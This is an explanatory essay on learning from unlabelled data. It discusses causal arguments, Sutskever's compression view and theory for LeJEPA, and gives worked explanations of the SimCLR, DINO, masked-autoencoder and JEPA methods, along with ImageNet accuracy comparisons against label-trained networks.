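Unlabelled data show only how common each input is, while a classifier has to predict which label goes with an input. Unlabelled data can therefore improve the classifier only if the distribution of inputs contains some information about how labels depend on inputs.

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012), Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues argue that whether unlabelled data helps predict y from x depends on which variable is the cause. Suppose x is the dose of a drug and y is whether the patient recovers. The dose affects recovery through the body's chemistry, which does not depend on how often doctors prescribe each dose. A million more prescription records without outcomes would show that 20 milligrams is the usual dose, but not whether it works.

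With handwritten digits, the label causes the image rather than the other way round, because the label is the digit the person intended to write. Images of 7s therefore resemble one another and form a cluster separate from the cluster of 1s. A learner can find these clusters without labels and needs only a few labels to name them. Hinton's story of the child who can already tell cows from sheep before hearing their names assumes that the animals' appearances cluster in the same way.

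Object recognition is a less clear case, because ImageNet's workers chose their labels after looking at the pictures. But when a picture shows a cat, the cat is a cause of both the picture and the worker's judgement. Schölkopf and colleagues include such common causes among the cases in which unlabelled data may help. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) describes learning from unlabelled data in these cases as possible in principle, which doesn't guarantee that the data will contain useful clusters.

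To test the idea, Schölkopf and colleagues reviewed published comparisons of learning with and without extra unlabelled data. In the clearest comparison, which involved predicting quantities, the extra data reduced the error on all seven datasets where the target was a cause of some of the inputs. It usually helped little on the nine datasets where the inputs caused the target. The evidence for classification was thinner, because the inputs caused the target in only one of eight datasets in one comparison and three of 26 in another. The researchers also judged the causal directions themselves, and they called the analysis preliminary. According to *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022), later work found a similar pattern in language processing.

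The argument overlooks one way unlabelled data can help even when the input is the cause. If a model is too simple to be accurate for every input, it should be accurate for the common ones, and unlabelled data show which those are. If more prescriptions showed that doses near 20 milligrams were common, a researcher could at least concentrate on that range.

Even where the two factors are related, extra unlabelled data may eventually stop helping, because the labels used in fine-tuning then limit performance. *On the Asymptotics of Self-Supervised Pre-training* (2026) studies when this happens in terms of the ratio of unlabelled to labelled examples.

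### Success is hard to measure without labels

Sutskever told Beyer that unsupervised learning is always a means to some other end. A system might train on many YouTube videos and then have to recognise objects, and the training succeeded if it made the recognition more accurate. This is a clear test, but measuring accuracy requires labels.

Measurements that use no labels are poor substitutes for those that do. Balestriero and LeCun's paired autoencoders had the same reconstruction error but very different accuracy, so a researcher could not have picked the more accurate one from the error alone. Locatello and colleagues tried several label-free measurements on their networks, and none reliably showed which networks had separated the causes.

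They also tested whether good settings carried over from one dataset to another. They picked the setting that had scored best, trained with it from a new random start, and compared the result with a network chosen at random. On the same dataset and by the same measure of separation, the chosen setting did at least as well 80.7 percent of the time. This fell to 59.3 percent on a different dataset, and to 54.9 percent, barely better than chance, when the measure changed too. They concluded that choosing a model without labels "remains an unsolved problem".

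Researchers therefore usually develop label-free methods by checking them against labelled tests such as linear evaluation. This uses some information from the labels, but very little by the counting used for Hinton's argument. A team that trains 1,000 networks and keeps the one with the best score takes at most log₂ 1,000, or about ten bits, from the labels, compared with 13 million bits in the ImageNet labels. But those ten bits may determine an important choice, such as how much of each picture to hide. Lao (2026), in *Position*, argues more broadly that human choices of data and objectives are also a form of supervision. A laboratory with a new kind of microscope cannot run a labelled test if nobody has labelled its images.

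### The compression argument

In his 2023 talk, Sutskever offered a general reason why unlabelled data should help. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* reports that he gave the talk at the Simons Institute at UC Berkeley.

He began with a special case in which learning without labels has to work. In a simple cipher, each letter of the alphabet stands for another. Someone with a long coded text and a lot of ordinary English can solve the cipher without any decoded examples, by looking for the substitution that makes the statistics of the two texts match. If q is the most common letter in the code, it probably stands for e, and usually only one substitution makes everything fit. Sutskever suggested that translation between languages could work the same way. But the method depends on the data being irregular. If both sources were the Gaussian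 discs described above, any rotation would match them equally well.

The general argument replaces prediction with compression. The two are equivalent, because a model that gives an event a probability of 1/8 can record it in three bits, and one that gives it 1/2 needs only one. Let X be a file of unlabelled data, Y the data for the task that matters, and |C(X)| the length of X after a compressor C has shortened it. A good compressor should do no worse on the two files joined together than on each one separately, apart from a small constant:

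|C(X, Y)| ≤ |C(X)| + |C(Y)| + constant

Suppose file X compresses to 1,000,000 bits and file Y to 10,000 when compressed separately, but compressing them together takes only 1,006,000 bits. The 4,000 bits saved come from patterns that the files share. Those patterns are exactly what X can contribute to predicting Y, and a better compressor finds more of them.

Sutskever measured success by regret, meaning how much better someone else could have done with the same unlabelled data. In theory, one compressor has almost none. It replaces a file by the shortest computer program that prints it, and the length of this program is the file's Kolmogorov complexity, K(X). No rival compressor C can beat it by much, because one program that prints X consists of C's own code followed by C's compressed file:

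K(X) ≤ |C(X)| + length of C's code + constant

The same reasoning applies to K(Y|X), the length of the shortest program that prints Y when given X. A learner that found this program would have got as much out of the unlabelled data as possible. Sutskever added, without giving the proof, that compressing X and Y together is just as good. This matters because joint compression resembles ordinary training, in which a network learns to give high probability to all the data at once.

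No computer can carry out this ideal compression, because there is no general procedure for finding the shortest program. Sutskever relates it to real networks by analogy. A large network can imitate many small programs, training searches among them, and a larger network should come closer to the ideal. According to *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?*, someone at the talk pointed out that the analogy fails in one respect, because the order of the data affects a neural network but not the ideal compressor.

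Even the ideal version of the argument guarantees only that no learner could get more help from the unlabelled data, not that the data will help. If X is pure noise, or a million prescriptions without outcomes, the learner gains nothing and has no regret. The argument is therefore consistent with the causal one. It also resolves the worry about texture only for an ideal compressor, which would capture every regularity in a photograph, including those that distinguish a Burmese cat from a Siamese. A real network has limited size and time, and may use both to model the grass instead.

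Sutskever's evidence for his claim that good enough prediction leads to useful features came from a 2020 OpenAI experiment. The researchers turned each picture into a sequence of pixels and trained a transformer to predict the next one, as a language model predicts the next word. The better the network predicted pixels, the better a linear classifier did on its features. The largest network had about six billion weights and worked on images of only 64 by 64 pixels. On ImageNet, it came close to, but did not match, the best label-free methods of the time. Sutskever called the experiment a proof of concept that took a lot of computing.

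In November 2025 he said in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If so, either the models are still far from the ideal compressor, or people rely on something the argument leaves out.

### When label-free training provably works

Sutskever conceded that compression does not explain why a linear classifier can so often use the features a network has learned. The shortest program might store information about cats in such a form that no single layer could extract it. Newer theories address this problem only for particular methods under stated conditions.

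One of these methods is LeJEPA, which *LeJEPA* (2025) introduced after arguing that methods in this area had developed faster than the theory behind them. It trains a network to give similar representations to two related views, such as neighbouring frames of a film. To prevent collapse, in which every picture gets the same representation, it also keeps the representations spread out in a Gaussian distribution.

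Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved that this can recover the hidden causes of the data. They assume that the causes are independent standard Gaussians and that each has the same correlation ρ between the two views. The network receives only the pictures, which may depend on the causes in a complicated way. Any feature it learns is some function of the causes, and this function can be split into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, with shares w₁, w₂, w₃ of its variance. The correlation of the feature between the two views is then

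w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

Because ρ is less than 1, its higher powers are smaller, and the sum is largest when the feature is entirely linear. With ρ = 0.9, a linear feature has a correlation of 0.9, and one that is half linear and half quadratic has a correlation of 0.855. Training for the greatest agreement therefore removes every nonlinear distortion and leaves a rotation of the true causes, the same ambiguity as with the discs. A linear classifier can undo this rotation.

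The researchers also proved that, among worlds where independent causes change through added random noise, the guarantee holds only for Gaussian ones. They checked their proofs in the proof language Lean, taking some standard results as given. In simulations with up to 2,048 causes, the recovery was almost perfect. The Gaussian condition made a large difference in tests with a simulated two-jointed robot arm. A linear function of the joint angles explained 95 percent of the variation in the representation when the angles were drawn from a Gaussian distribution, but never more than 50 percent when the pictures came from an arm reaching for targets.

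Within this theory, the training error also indicates how well the network has recovered the causes, so a researcher could judge the result without labels. But nobody can tell from pictures alone whether the causes behind them are Gaussian. *DSReg* (2026) pursues the stronger goal of recovering each cause separately rather than a rotated mixture of them.

For many purposes it is enough to know whether the features will support a particular task. *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (2025) presents a bound on a classifier's later error in terms of the training error of SimCLR, the method Hinton helped to develop. In *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026) ask which tasks a network can still do after learning that two altered copies of a picture belong together. In their example, the pictures are photographs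 of faces. If the alterations change the colours at random, the network may learn to represent whether someone is smiling but not the colour of their hair.

In their idealised version of such training, a network with room for r features keeps the r that are most stable between the two copies. How well it can do a yes-or-no task depends on how much these features overlap with the best possible predictor of the answer:

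B = β₁² + β₂² + … + βᵣ²

Here β₁ is the overlap with the first feature, and so on. B ranges from 0, when the features contain none of the information the task needs, to 1, when they contain all of it. Suppose a network keeps two features, whose overlaps with smiling are 0.8 and 0.5. Then B is 0.64 + 0.25 = 0.89. The theory guarantees that a simple classifier trained on 100 labelled examples of each answer will be wrong at most about 12 percent of the time. Almost all of that 12 percent comes from information the features have lost, so more labels would hardly improve the guarantee.

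Luthra and colleagues tested this on 40 attributes of celebrity faces. For some attributes, B came close to 1 with a moderate number of features, but the average stayed well below 1. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, they estimated B from the features that were stable between copies, which they had found without labels. These estimates typically differed from the directly measured value by less than 0.05. The theory assumes that training is perfect and that each task has two equally common answers.

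This makes the first difficulty, that the objective does not specify what matters, more precise. The objective trains the network to keep whatever the alterations leave unchanged, and a person chooses the alterations. Randomly changing the colours is a good choice for someone who wants to recognise smiles but a bad one for someone who wants to sort people by hair colour, and nothing in the photographs shows which of them will use the network.

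## How do current methods learn from unlabelled images and video?

A network trained to give two altered copies of a photograph the same representation can succeed by giving every photograph the same representation, such as a list of zeros. This is called complete collapse, and the network learns nothing. In partial collapse, the representations still differ from picture to picture but vary along only a few of their dimensions. Labels prevent complete collapse, because a network that represents a cat and a dog identically cannot give them different names. Methods without labels need another safeguard, and each one in use has its own drawback.

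### Contrastive learning

In *A Self-Organizing Neural Network That Discovers Surfaces in Random-Dot Stereograms* (1992), Becker and Hinton wrote that standard backpropagation was implausible as a model of perceptual learning because it needs an external teacher to specify the desired output. They replaced the teacher with signals that the network derives from its own input, assuming that different parts of sensory input have common causes in the world.

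A random-dot stereogram shows each eye a field of random dots, and small sideways shifts between the two fields make a surface appear at some depth. Becker and Hinton gave small modules separate but related parts of the input, such as neighbouring patches. The dots in one patch don't help predict the dots in the next, but the surface usually has a similar depth in both. Modules trained to produce outputs that agree therefore have to represent depth.

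They could also agree by always producing the same number. The 1992 method ruled this out by rewarding mutual information, which is how much one output reveals about the other. If each output can take eight equally likely values and the two always match, their mutual information is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If both are always 5, neither reveals anything about the other, so it is zero.

Hinton returned to the idea at Google. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, trace their method, SimCLR, back to his work with Becker. Instead of neighbouring patches, SimCLR compares altered copies of whole photographs:

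1. Take a batch of photographs, for example 4,096.
2. Make two copies of each. Cut a random piece out of each copy and resize it to a standard size, then flip, recolour and blur it at random.
3. Run every copy through the encoder, the network that will later do useful work, to get a representation of 2,048 numbers.
4. Run each representation through a small extra network, the projection head, to get 128 numbers.
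5. Compare these 128 numbers for every pair of copies in the batch, and compute a loss that is low when each copy resembles its partner more than it resembles the others.
6. Use backpropagation to adjust the encoder and the projection head, then take the next batch. When training ends, discard the head.

The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For each copy, the loss is

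loss = −ln [ e^(s₊/τ) / Σ e^(sₖ/τ) ]

where s₊ is the similarity to the copy's partner, the sum runs over every other copy in the batch, including the partner, and τ is the temperature.

Suppose a copy has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and of 0.1 and 0.0 to copies of two other photographs. At a temperature of 0.5, the three terms are e^1.8 = 6.05, e^0.2 = 1.22 and e^0 = 1. The network therefore gives the true partner a probability of 6.05/8.27 = 0.73, and the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31.

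If the network collapsed, all three similarities would be 1, so the true partner would get a probability of one third and the loss would rise to 1.10. In a batch of 4,096 photographs, with 8,191 candidates for each copy, the loss would be about 9. Training therefore discourages collapse, because it produces such a high loss.

The temperature controls how strongly training focuses on the other photographs with high similarity scores. If one of them had a similarity of 0.8 and another a similarity of 0.0, training at a temperature of 0.5 would push about five times as hard against the first as against the second. At 0.1, it would push about 3,000 times as hard. Chen and his co-authors got their best results with a temperature low enough to concentrate training on difficult cases, but not so low that only the most difficult ones counted.

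The drawback of this safeguard is that each photograph must be compared with many others. With 8,192 photographs in a batch, each copy has 16,382 negatives, or copies of other photographs. Large batches helped most in short training runs, and small ones caught up with longer training. Other contrastive methods take negatives from a memory bank of representations stored from earlier batches. Either way, the loss treats every other photograph as different, so it pushes apart the representations of two Burmese cats just as it does those of a cat and a lorry.

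### Why SimCLR has to change the colours

If cropping is the only change made to the photographs, the network can match crops by their colours without learning anything about what they show. Chen and colleagues, including Hinton, explain that most crops of one photograph share similar colours. If one crop shows a frog's head and another its leg, both will be mostly green. The researchers plotted how often each pixel intensity occurred in different crops, and found that these histograms were enough to tell photographs apart. Changing the colours at random removes that clue.

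The researchers presented this as a conjecture, but their experiments support it. With only one kind of alteration, the network could match the copies almost perfectly and still learn poor features. Adding a second kind made the matching harder and the features much better, and the best pair was cropping and colour changes. Stronger colour changes also improved the network trained without labels but slightly harmed one trained with labels, which has no matching task to solve by a shortcut.

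Another shortcut in SimCLR came from splitting each batch over many processors. A standard step called batch normalisation rescales a network's outputs using averages over the pictures on one processor. Both copies of a photograph were on the same processor, so these shared averages could help the network match them. SimCLR prevented this by computing the averages across all the processors.

The projection head limits how much information the encoder loses because of the alterations. Much of the loss happens in the head, and the researchers then discard the head. In a test with rotated pictures, a classifier identified the rotation 67.6 percent of the time from the encoder's representation but only 25.6 percent of the time from the head's output, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

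The mismatch that puzzled Sutskever also appears in SimCLR. When Chen and his colleagues compared the lists of numbers by length as well as direction, the network became better at finding the true partner, but its features became worse for recognising objects.

### Self-distillation

DINO avoids collapse without comparing each photograph with others. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) bases the method on distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. The teacher is usually a large network that has already learned the task. DINO starts without one, so it makes a teacher out of earlier versions of the student.

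For each photograph, a program cuts out two large crops and several small ones and alters them much as SimCLR does. The student processes all the crops, and the teacher processes only the large ones. Each network turns its output into probabilities over a long list of categories that nobody has named, about 256,000 of them in DINOv3. The student's weights then change to reduce

loss = − Σ Pₜ(k) ln Pₛ(k)

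where Pₜ(k) and Pₛ(k) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to category k for two different crops of the same photograph. When the student receives a crop that shows only an ear, it has to predict how the teacher responds to a crop that shows most of the cat.

Backpropagation changes only the student. After each step, the teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's:

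θₜ ← λθₜ + (1 − λ)θₛ

Here θₜ and θₛ are the teacher's and student's weights. λ starts at 0.996, so each update at first moves the teacher's weights 0.4 percent of the way toward the student's. Later in training, each update moves them even less.

This arrangement can collapse in two ways. Both networks could put every photograph in the same category, or they could always give every category the same probability. DINO prevents the first by centring the teacher's raw outputs, which means subtracting their running average over recent photographs. It prevents the second by sharpening, which uses a lower temperature for the teacher than for the student and so concentrates the teacher's probabilities on fewer categories.

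Suppose there are three categories, the teacher's average outputs for them are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and its outputs for one photograph are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. Without centring, the first category would get the highest probability for this photograph, as it would for nearly every other. Subtracting the averages leaves 0, 0.2 and 0, so the highest probability goes to the second category, the only one where this photograph's output is above average. At a teacher temperature of 0.05, that probability is 0.96. At the student's temperature of 0.1, the same numbers would give only 0.79, so the student has to produce larger differences between its outputs to match the teacher.

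Centring pushes the outputs towards uniformity, and sharpening pushes them towards a single dominant output, so each prevents the collapse that the other encourages. When Caron and her colleagues removed either one, the network collapsed in the way they expected. *The Common Stability Mechanism behind most Self-Supervised Learning Approaches* (2024) repeated the test on a smaller version of ImageNet, removing only centring, and found the same result.

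The teacher also has to change slowly. When Caron and colleagues used an exact copy of the current student as the teacher, accuracy on ImageNet was 0.1 percent, the same as guessing. A copy of the student from the previous pass through the data worked fairly well as the teacher, and the moving average worked best. This averaged teacher was more accurate than the student throughout training. They think averaging many versions of a network works like pooling the answers of several networks, so the student always has something better to imitate.

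DINO can learn from small batches because it needs no negatives. However, it requires a second network and a careful balance between the centring rate, the averaging rate and two temperatures. This balance works in experiments, but the loss does not penalise collapse. If both networks assigned every image to the same category with certainty, the loss would be zero.

### Keeping the local features of DINOv3

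DINOv2 kept the student and teacher networks and added a task for local detail. The networks divide each picture into small square patches and produce a representation for each patch and one for the whole picture. The program hides some patches from the student, which must predict the teacher's output for them. DINOv2 also replaced centring with a stricter procedure that, according to *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (2026), spreads the assignments evenly over the categories. Another term in the loss pushes the representations in a batch apart.

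These measures prevented complete collapse, but a slower problem appeared in large models. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained a network with 6.7 billion weights, about six times as many as the largest DINOv2 model. It kept getting better at classifying whole pictures as it trained, but after about 200,000 steps it became worse at tasks that depend on individual patches, such as tracing the outline of an object. Its representation of a patch on one object increasingly resembled those of unrelated patches elsewhere in the picture. The patch representations also became more like the representation of the whole picture, which is useful for naming a scene but not for finding the boundaries between objects.

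Their solution, Gram anchoring, uses an earlier version of the teacher whose local features were still good. For each picture, it compares every patch with every other patch in both networks and penalises changes in these similarities:

loss = ‖XₛXₛᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

Each row of Xₛ is the student's representation of one patch, scaled to length 1, and each row of X_G is the earlier network's representation of the same patch, scaled the same way. Multiplying each matrix by its transpose gives a table of similarities between patches. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 256 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so each table has 256 × 256 = 65,536 entries. If the patches showing a cat's ear and the grass behind it have a similarity of 0.1 in the earlier network and 0.6 in the student, that entry adds (0.6 − 0.1)² = 0.25 to the loss.

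The representations themselves can still change. For example, if they all rotated together, every similarity would stay the same and the penalty would be zero. The student can therefore keep learning about whole pictures while preserving the relations between patches.

Siméoni and her colleagues introduced the penalty only after a million steps, and it repaired badly degraded features within about 10,000 more. It had little effect on how well the model classified whole pictures. Anchors from steps 100,000 and 200,000 gave about the same results, but an anchor from step 1,000,000 was worse because its own features had already degraded. Someone therefore has to determine when the local features are still good, which in practice means testing them on labelled outlines.

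*HERO* (2026) adopted the method for images of tissue from cancer patients, also with an anchor from step 200,000. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) tested in more detail whether patches retain information about their appearance and whether a network can match the same part of an object across two views. Anchoring to a DINO network greatly improved matching in a medium-sized model. In a larger model, it mainly preserved appearance and did not reliably improve matching. This makes sense because the penalty compares patches only within one view and does not require the same part to look alike in two.

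Seitzer, Oquab and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked on DINOv3, have since tried to replace this collection of remedies. *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning* presents their method, JEM, which keeps a student and a teacher but trains them directly to agree on corresponding patches in two views. Separate terms in the loss preserve information and structure. Training was stable up to seven billion weights, and at that size JEM beat DINOv3 at dividing scenes into labelled objects and regions, with a twelfth of the data and no later repair stage.

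### Masked prediction

A masked autoencoder hides part of a picture and learns to fill it in. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) divides a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches and hides 147 of them at random. The encoder processes only the 49 visible patches. A smaller network, the decoder, then receives the encoder's output and a placeholder marking the position of each hidden patch, and predicts the missing pixels. The loss is the average squared difference between the predicted and true pixels of the hidden patches. After training, the researchers discard the decoder and give the encoder whole pictures.

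The network cannot achieve a low error by collapsing completely, because its targets are pixels, which it cannot change. If the encoder gave every photograph the same representation, the decoder would have to fill in the same patches for a frog and a lorry. The method therefore needs no negatives and no teacher. It doesn't need colour changes either, since matching colours is no longer a shortcut, and adding them made the features slightly worse.

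The masked autoencoder hides 75 percent of the picture, while BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words, typically hides 15 percent of the text. Kaiming He and colleagues attribute the difference to how much information text and images contain. People write sentences to convey meaning, so guessing even one missing word in seven requires some understanding of the rest. Pictures are highly redundant, so a network can fill in a missing patch of grass by continuing the texture around it. When three quarters of the patches are missing, the network often has no nearby patch to copy and needs to recognise the object.

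Hiding patches at random gave better features than keeping one patch in every four on a regular grid, which leaves a visible patch next to every hidden one. It also worked better than hiding the same share of the picture in large blocks, which may leave too little evidence to guess sensibly what is missing.

Hiding three quarters of the patches makes training about three times faster, because the encoder processes only the remaining quarter. Adding placeholders for the hidden patches to the encoder's input lowered accuracy in linear evaluation by 14 percentage points, probably because the encoder was then trained on placeholders that ordinary pictures don't contain.

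The drawback of this protection is that the network has to reconstruct pixels whether or not they are useful for recognition. The last layers of an autoencoder tend to specialise in reconstruction. Kaiming He and his co-authors reduced the problem by making the decoder deeper, so that more of this specialisation happened there and was discarded with the decoder after pre-training. Going from one decoder layer to eight raised linear evaluation accuracy by eight percentage points but made almost no difference after fine-tuning, which can adapt the encoder's last layers to recognition.

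### Prediction in representation space

Some details of a scene are unpredictable however well a network understands it. In a film of a ball rolling across a field, a network can predict the ball's path but not the position of every blade of grass. A network that has to predict pixels is penalised for each blade it misplaces. In 2022 LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in which a network predicts a representation of the missing part of an image or video instead of its pixels, so it can leave out unpredictable details such as the grass.

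Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, applied this to more than a million hours of video from the internet, along with a million photographs that they treated as films in which nothing moves. The method divides each clip into small blocks, each two frames long and 16 by 16 pixels across. A clip of 16 frames at 256 by 256 pixels has 2,048 blocks. Training then works as follows:

1. Remove some of the blocks and run the rest through the encoder.
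2. Give the encoder's output to a second network, the predictor, with placeholders that mark where the missing blocks were.
3. Run the complete clip through a slowly updated copy of the encoder, whose weights are a moving average of the encoder's own.
4. Adjust the encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference between the predicted and actual representations of the missing blocks.

In symbols, the loss is

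loss = ‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

where x is the clip with blocks missing, y is the complete clip, E is the encoder, Ē is its averaged copy, P is the predictor and Δ marks the missing positions. The double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences. If the predictor outputs 0.2 and 0.7 where the target is 0.5 and 0.6, the loss is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4.

Collapse is possible again, because the network now produces its own targets. If the encoder turned every block into zeros, its averaged copy would eventually do the same, and every prediction would be perfect. V-JEPA 2 reduces this risk in much the same way as DINO. Backpropagation does not change the averaged copy, so training cannot reduce the loss by moving the targets directly towards the predictions. The copy changes only gradually as the encoder does. But a collapsed network would still have a loss of zero, so a falling loss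 may mean that the network is either learning or collapsing.

After this training, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm. The predictor takes the current frame and an action, and predicts the encoder's representation of the next frame. A robot can use these predictions to choose actions that should bring the scene closer to a picture of the goal. In two laboratories whose robots had contributed no training data, robot arms using this method picked up objects and put them down elsewhere.

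V-JEPA 2 applies its loss only to missing blocks, so the visible ones have no direct target. *JEPA-WAM* (2026) reports that a later version, V-JEPA 2.1, produces better local features. According to *Human-JEPA* (2026), V-JEPA 2.1 does this by adding a loss at the visible positions, with targets taken from several layers of the network. *Human-JEPA* also notes that these targets drift as the student changes. Its own network started from an existing trained model and took its local targets from a frozen copy of that model, much as DINOv3 uses an earlier teacher.

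A single prediction also cannot represent two possible futures. If a ball balanced on a ridge may roll left or right, the guess with the lowest squared error lies in the middle, where the ball will almost certainly not be. *VJEPA* (2026), whose V stands for "variational", shows that training with squared error amounts to assuming a bell curve of fixed width around each prediction. It trains the network to predict a distribution instead, so the uncertainty can vary with the scene.

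### LeJEPA's constraint on the distribution

Balestriero and LeCun compare the existing safeguards against collapse to a game of Whac-A-Mole. *LeJEPA* removes the teacher, the block on backpropagation and the separate predictor, and instead puts the penalty for collapse in the loss:

loss = (1 − λ) × disagreement between views + λ × departure from a Gaussian

The second part requires the representations of a whole batch to form a Gaussian cloud with the same spread in every direction. Balestriero and LeCun recommend λ = 0.05.

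They chose this shape because the designer does not know what tasks the network will face. If a representation varies widely along one dimension and hardly at all along another, a simple classifier will do badly on any task that depends on the narrow dimension. When the total spread is fixed, making it equal in every direction gives the best result on the worst-case task.

Checking the shape of a cloud with hundreds of dimensions directly would take a lot of computation. The penalty, called SIGReg, relies on a theorem that two distributions are identical if their projections onto every line match. At each step it projects the batch onto random lines and checks whether the numbers on each line follow a standard bell curve, by averaging cos(tx) and sin(tx) over the projected numbers x for several values of t. For a standard bell curve, the first average should be e^(−t²/2) and the second zero.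 At t = 1, the target for the cosine is 0.61. If the network had collapsed and every number were 0, the cosine average would be 1, and the loss would rise.

Using new lines at each step checks more and more directions as training continues, though no finite set of lines can check them all. In the researchers' tests, as few as 16 new lines per step worked better than thousands of fixed ones. The method takes about 50 lines of code and worked with about 50 network designs from eight families.

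LeJEPA also offers a partial answer to the problem of choosing a model without labels. Across many training runs, the ranking of networks by their loss had a correlation of about 85 percent with their ranking by later accuracy. A correction for λ raised this to nearly 99 percent, but it relied on labels because the researchers chose a number in it by looking at accuracy. The uncorrected ranking did not use labels.

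Das and Chaudhari (2026) showed in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that SIGReg can miss partial collapse. They constructed batches of 256 64-dimensional representations that varied along only 48 dimensions, and adjusted the batches to make SIGReg's penalty as small as possible. SIGReg's test accepted all of these batches as Gaussian. It still accepted 90 percent of batches that varied along only 32 dimensions.

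The reason is that a random line usually passes through both the used and the unused dimensions, so the projected numbers look almost normal. Suppose a representation has d dimensions and uses only r of them, with its total spread unchanged. The variance along a random line then differs from line to line by an amount whose own variance is

2(d − r) / (r(d + 2))

With d = 64 and r = 48, this is about 0.010. Estimating the variance from a batch of 256 adds random error with a variance of about 2/256, or 0.008, so the sign of collapse is barely larger than the noise. Projecting onto more lines does not help, because neither number depends on how many lines are used. A batch of 1,024 cuts the noise to 0.002, which is low enough for the test to detect the collapse. LeJEPA therefore has a drawback much like SimCLR's, since it needs many pictures at once to detect that some dimensions are missing.

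Das and Chaudhari also found that the two parts of the loss conflict. In a round Gaussian cloud, the length of a representation is independent of its direction. But the disagreement between views grows with the square of the length, so training can reduce it by giving shorter representations to ambiguous pictures, whose views disagree most. Suppose the views of a clear picture differ in direction by 0.1, those of an ambiguous one differ by 0.4, and the available lengths are 1 and 2. If the clear picture gets the greater length, the total disagreement is 4 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.8. If the ambiguous picture gets it, the total is 1.7. In LeJEPA's trained networks, ambiguous pictures did tend to have shorter representations.

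Their replacement, PolarReg, controls the lengths and directions separately and lets them depend on each other. By comparing the directions of every pair of pictures in a batch, it detected all the partly collapsed batches that SIGReg had missed. On ImageNet, it matched the final accuracy of LeJEPA and its variants in less than a quarter of the training time. It also used the same settings throughout, whereas LeJEPA's accuracy on a smaller set of photographs varied by up to 7.7 points depending on λ.

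SIGReg can still be useful alongside other safeguards. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) added it to I-JEPA, the version of LeCun's architecture for still images, and kept the averaged encoder. The effective number of dimensions in use rose from 107 to 186. A different remedy, ResidualPred, did better in the same test, and combining the two raised the number further.

*Beyond Isotropy in JEPAs* (2026) questions whether any fixed shape can be the right target. A round cloud treats all directions the same, which is reasonable if nothing is known about later tasks. When the data have a known structure, such as the laws of motion that connect one frame to the next, a different shape may suit them better. The paper proposes building this structure into the predictor and requiring only a minimum spread in the representations, enough to discourage collapse without making the spread equal in every direction.

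## How close does label-free vision come to training with labels?

In 2020, SimCLR, the contrastive method that Hinton helped to develop, matched a label-trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but it needed about 16 times as many weights. ResNet-50 is a standard convolutional network with 24 million weights. After training on all the labels, it classifies about 76.6 percent of the validation photographs correctly. When Chen and colleagues trained the same network with SimCLR, it scored 69.3 percent under linear evaluation. A version with layers four times as wide and 375 million weights scored 76.5 percent.

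### ImageNet accuracy since 2020

A few months later, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) made a fairer comparison in *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners*. They trained networks of each size both with labels and with SimCLRv2, an improved version of SimCLR. Labels were ahead by 4.9 points in the smallest network, but by only 0.7 points in the largest, which had 795 million weights. The label-free networks went through the photographs 800 times and the label-trained ones only 90 times. This difference probably did not decide the result, because longer training had not improved label-trained networks in the SimCLR experiments.

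Researchers then used datasets larger than ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) used 142 million images, and *DINOv3* (Siméoni and colleagues) used about 1.7 billion. The table compares their linear evaluation results with those of label-trained networks of the time.

| Year | Method | Training images | Weights | Label-free accuracy | Label-trained accuracy |
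|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | SimCLR | 1.28 million | 24 million | 69.3% | 76.6% (same size) |
| 2020 | SimCLR, wider network | 1.28 million | 375 million | 76.5% | 76.6% (24 million weights) |
| 2020 | SimCLRv2 | 1.28 million | 795 million | 79.8% | 80.5% (same size) |
| 2023 | DINOv2 | 142 million | 1.1 billion | 86.5% | 89.5% (22 billion weights) |
| 2025 | DINOv3 | 1.7 billion | 6.7 billion | 88.4% | 89.5% (22 billion weights) |

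The gap had almost closed by the end of 2020, then widened again because label-trained networks also got more data. The label-trained network with 22 billion weights learned from three to four billion labelled photographs. Its developers tested it slightly differently, so DINOv3's deficit of 1.1 points is approximate. The improvement from DINOv2 to DINOv3 is also smaller than it looks, because DINOv2 scored 87.3 percent when Siméoni and colleagues retested it on larger versions of the pictures.

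DINOv3 moves ahead on ObjectNet, a set of deliberately difficult photographs of everyday objects. A classifier that had learned its categories from ordinary ImageNet photographs got 79.0 percent of them right with DINOv3's features and 74.3 percent with those of the label-trained 22-billion-weight network. On paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet's categories, the label-trained network was ahead by 94.3 to 91.1 percent. For recognising objects, the best label-free features are now about as good as the best features learned from labels.

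### How much is left for labels to do?

Linear evaluation still uses every ImageNet label to train the final layer. But Hinton's story about cows and sheep implies that a learner that can already tell the categories apart should need only a few labels to learn their names.

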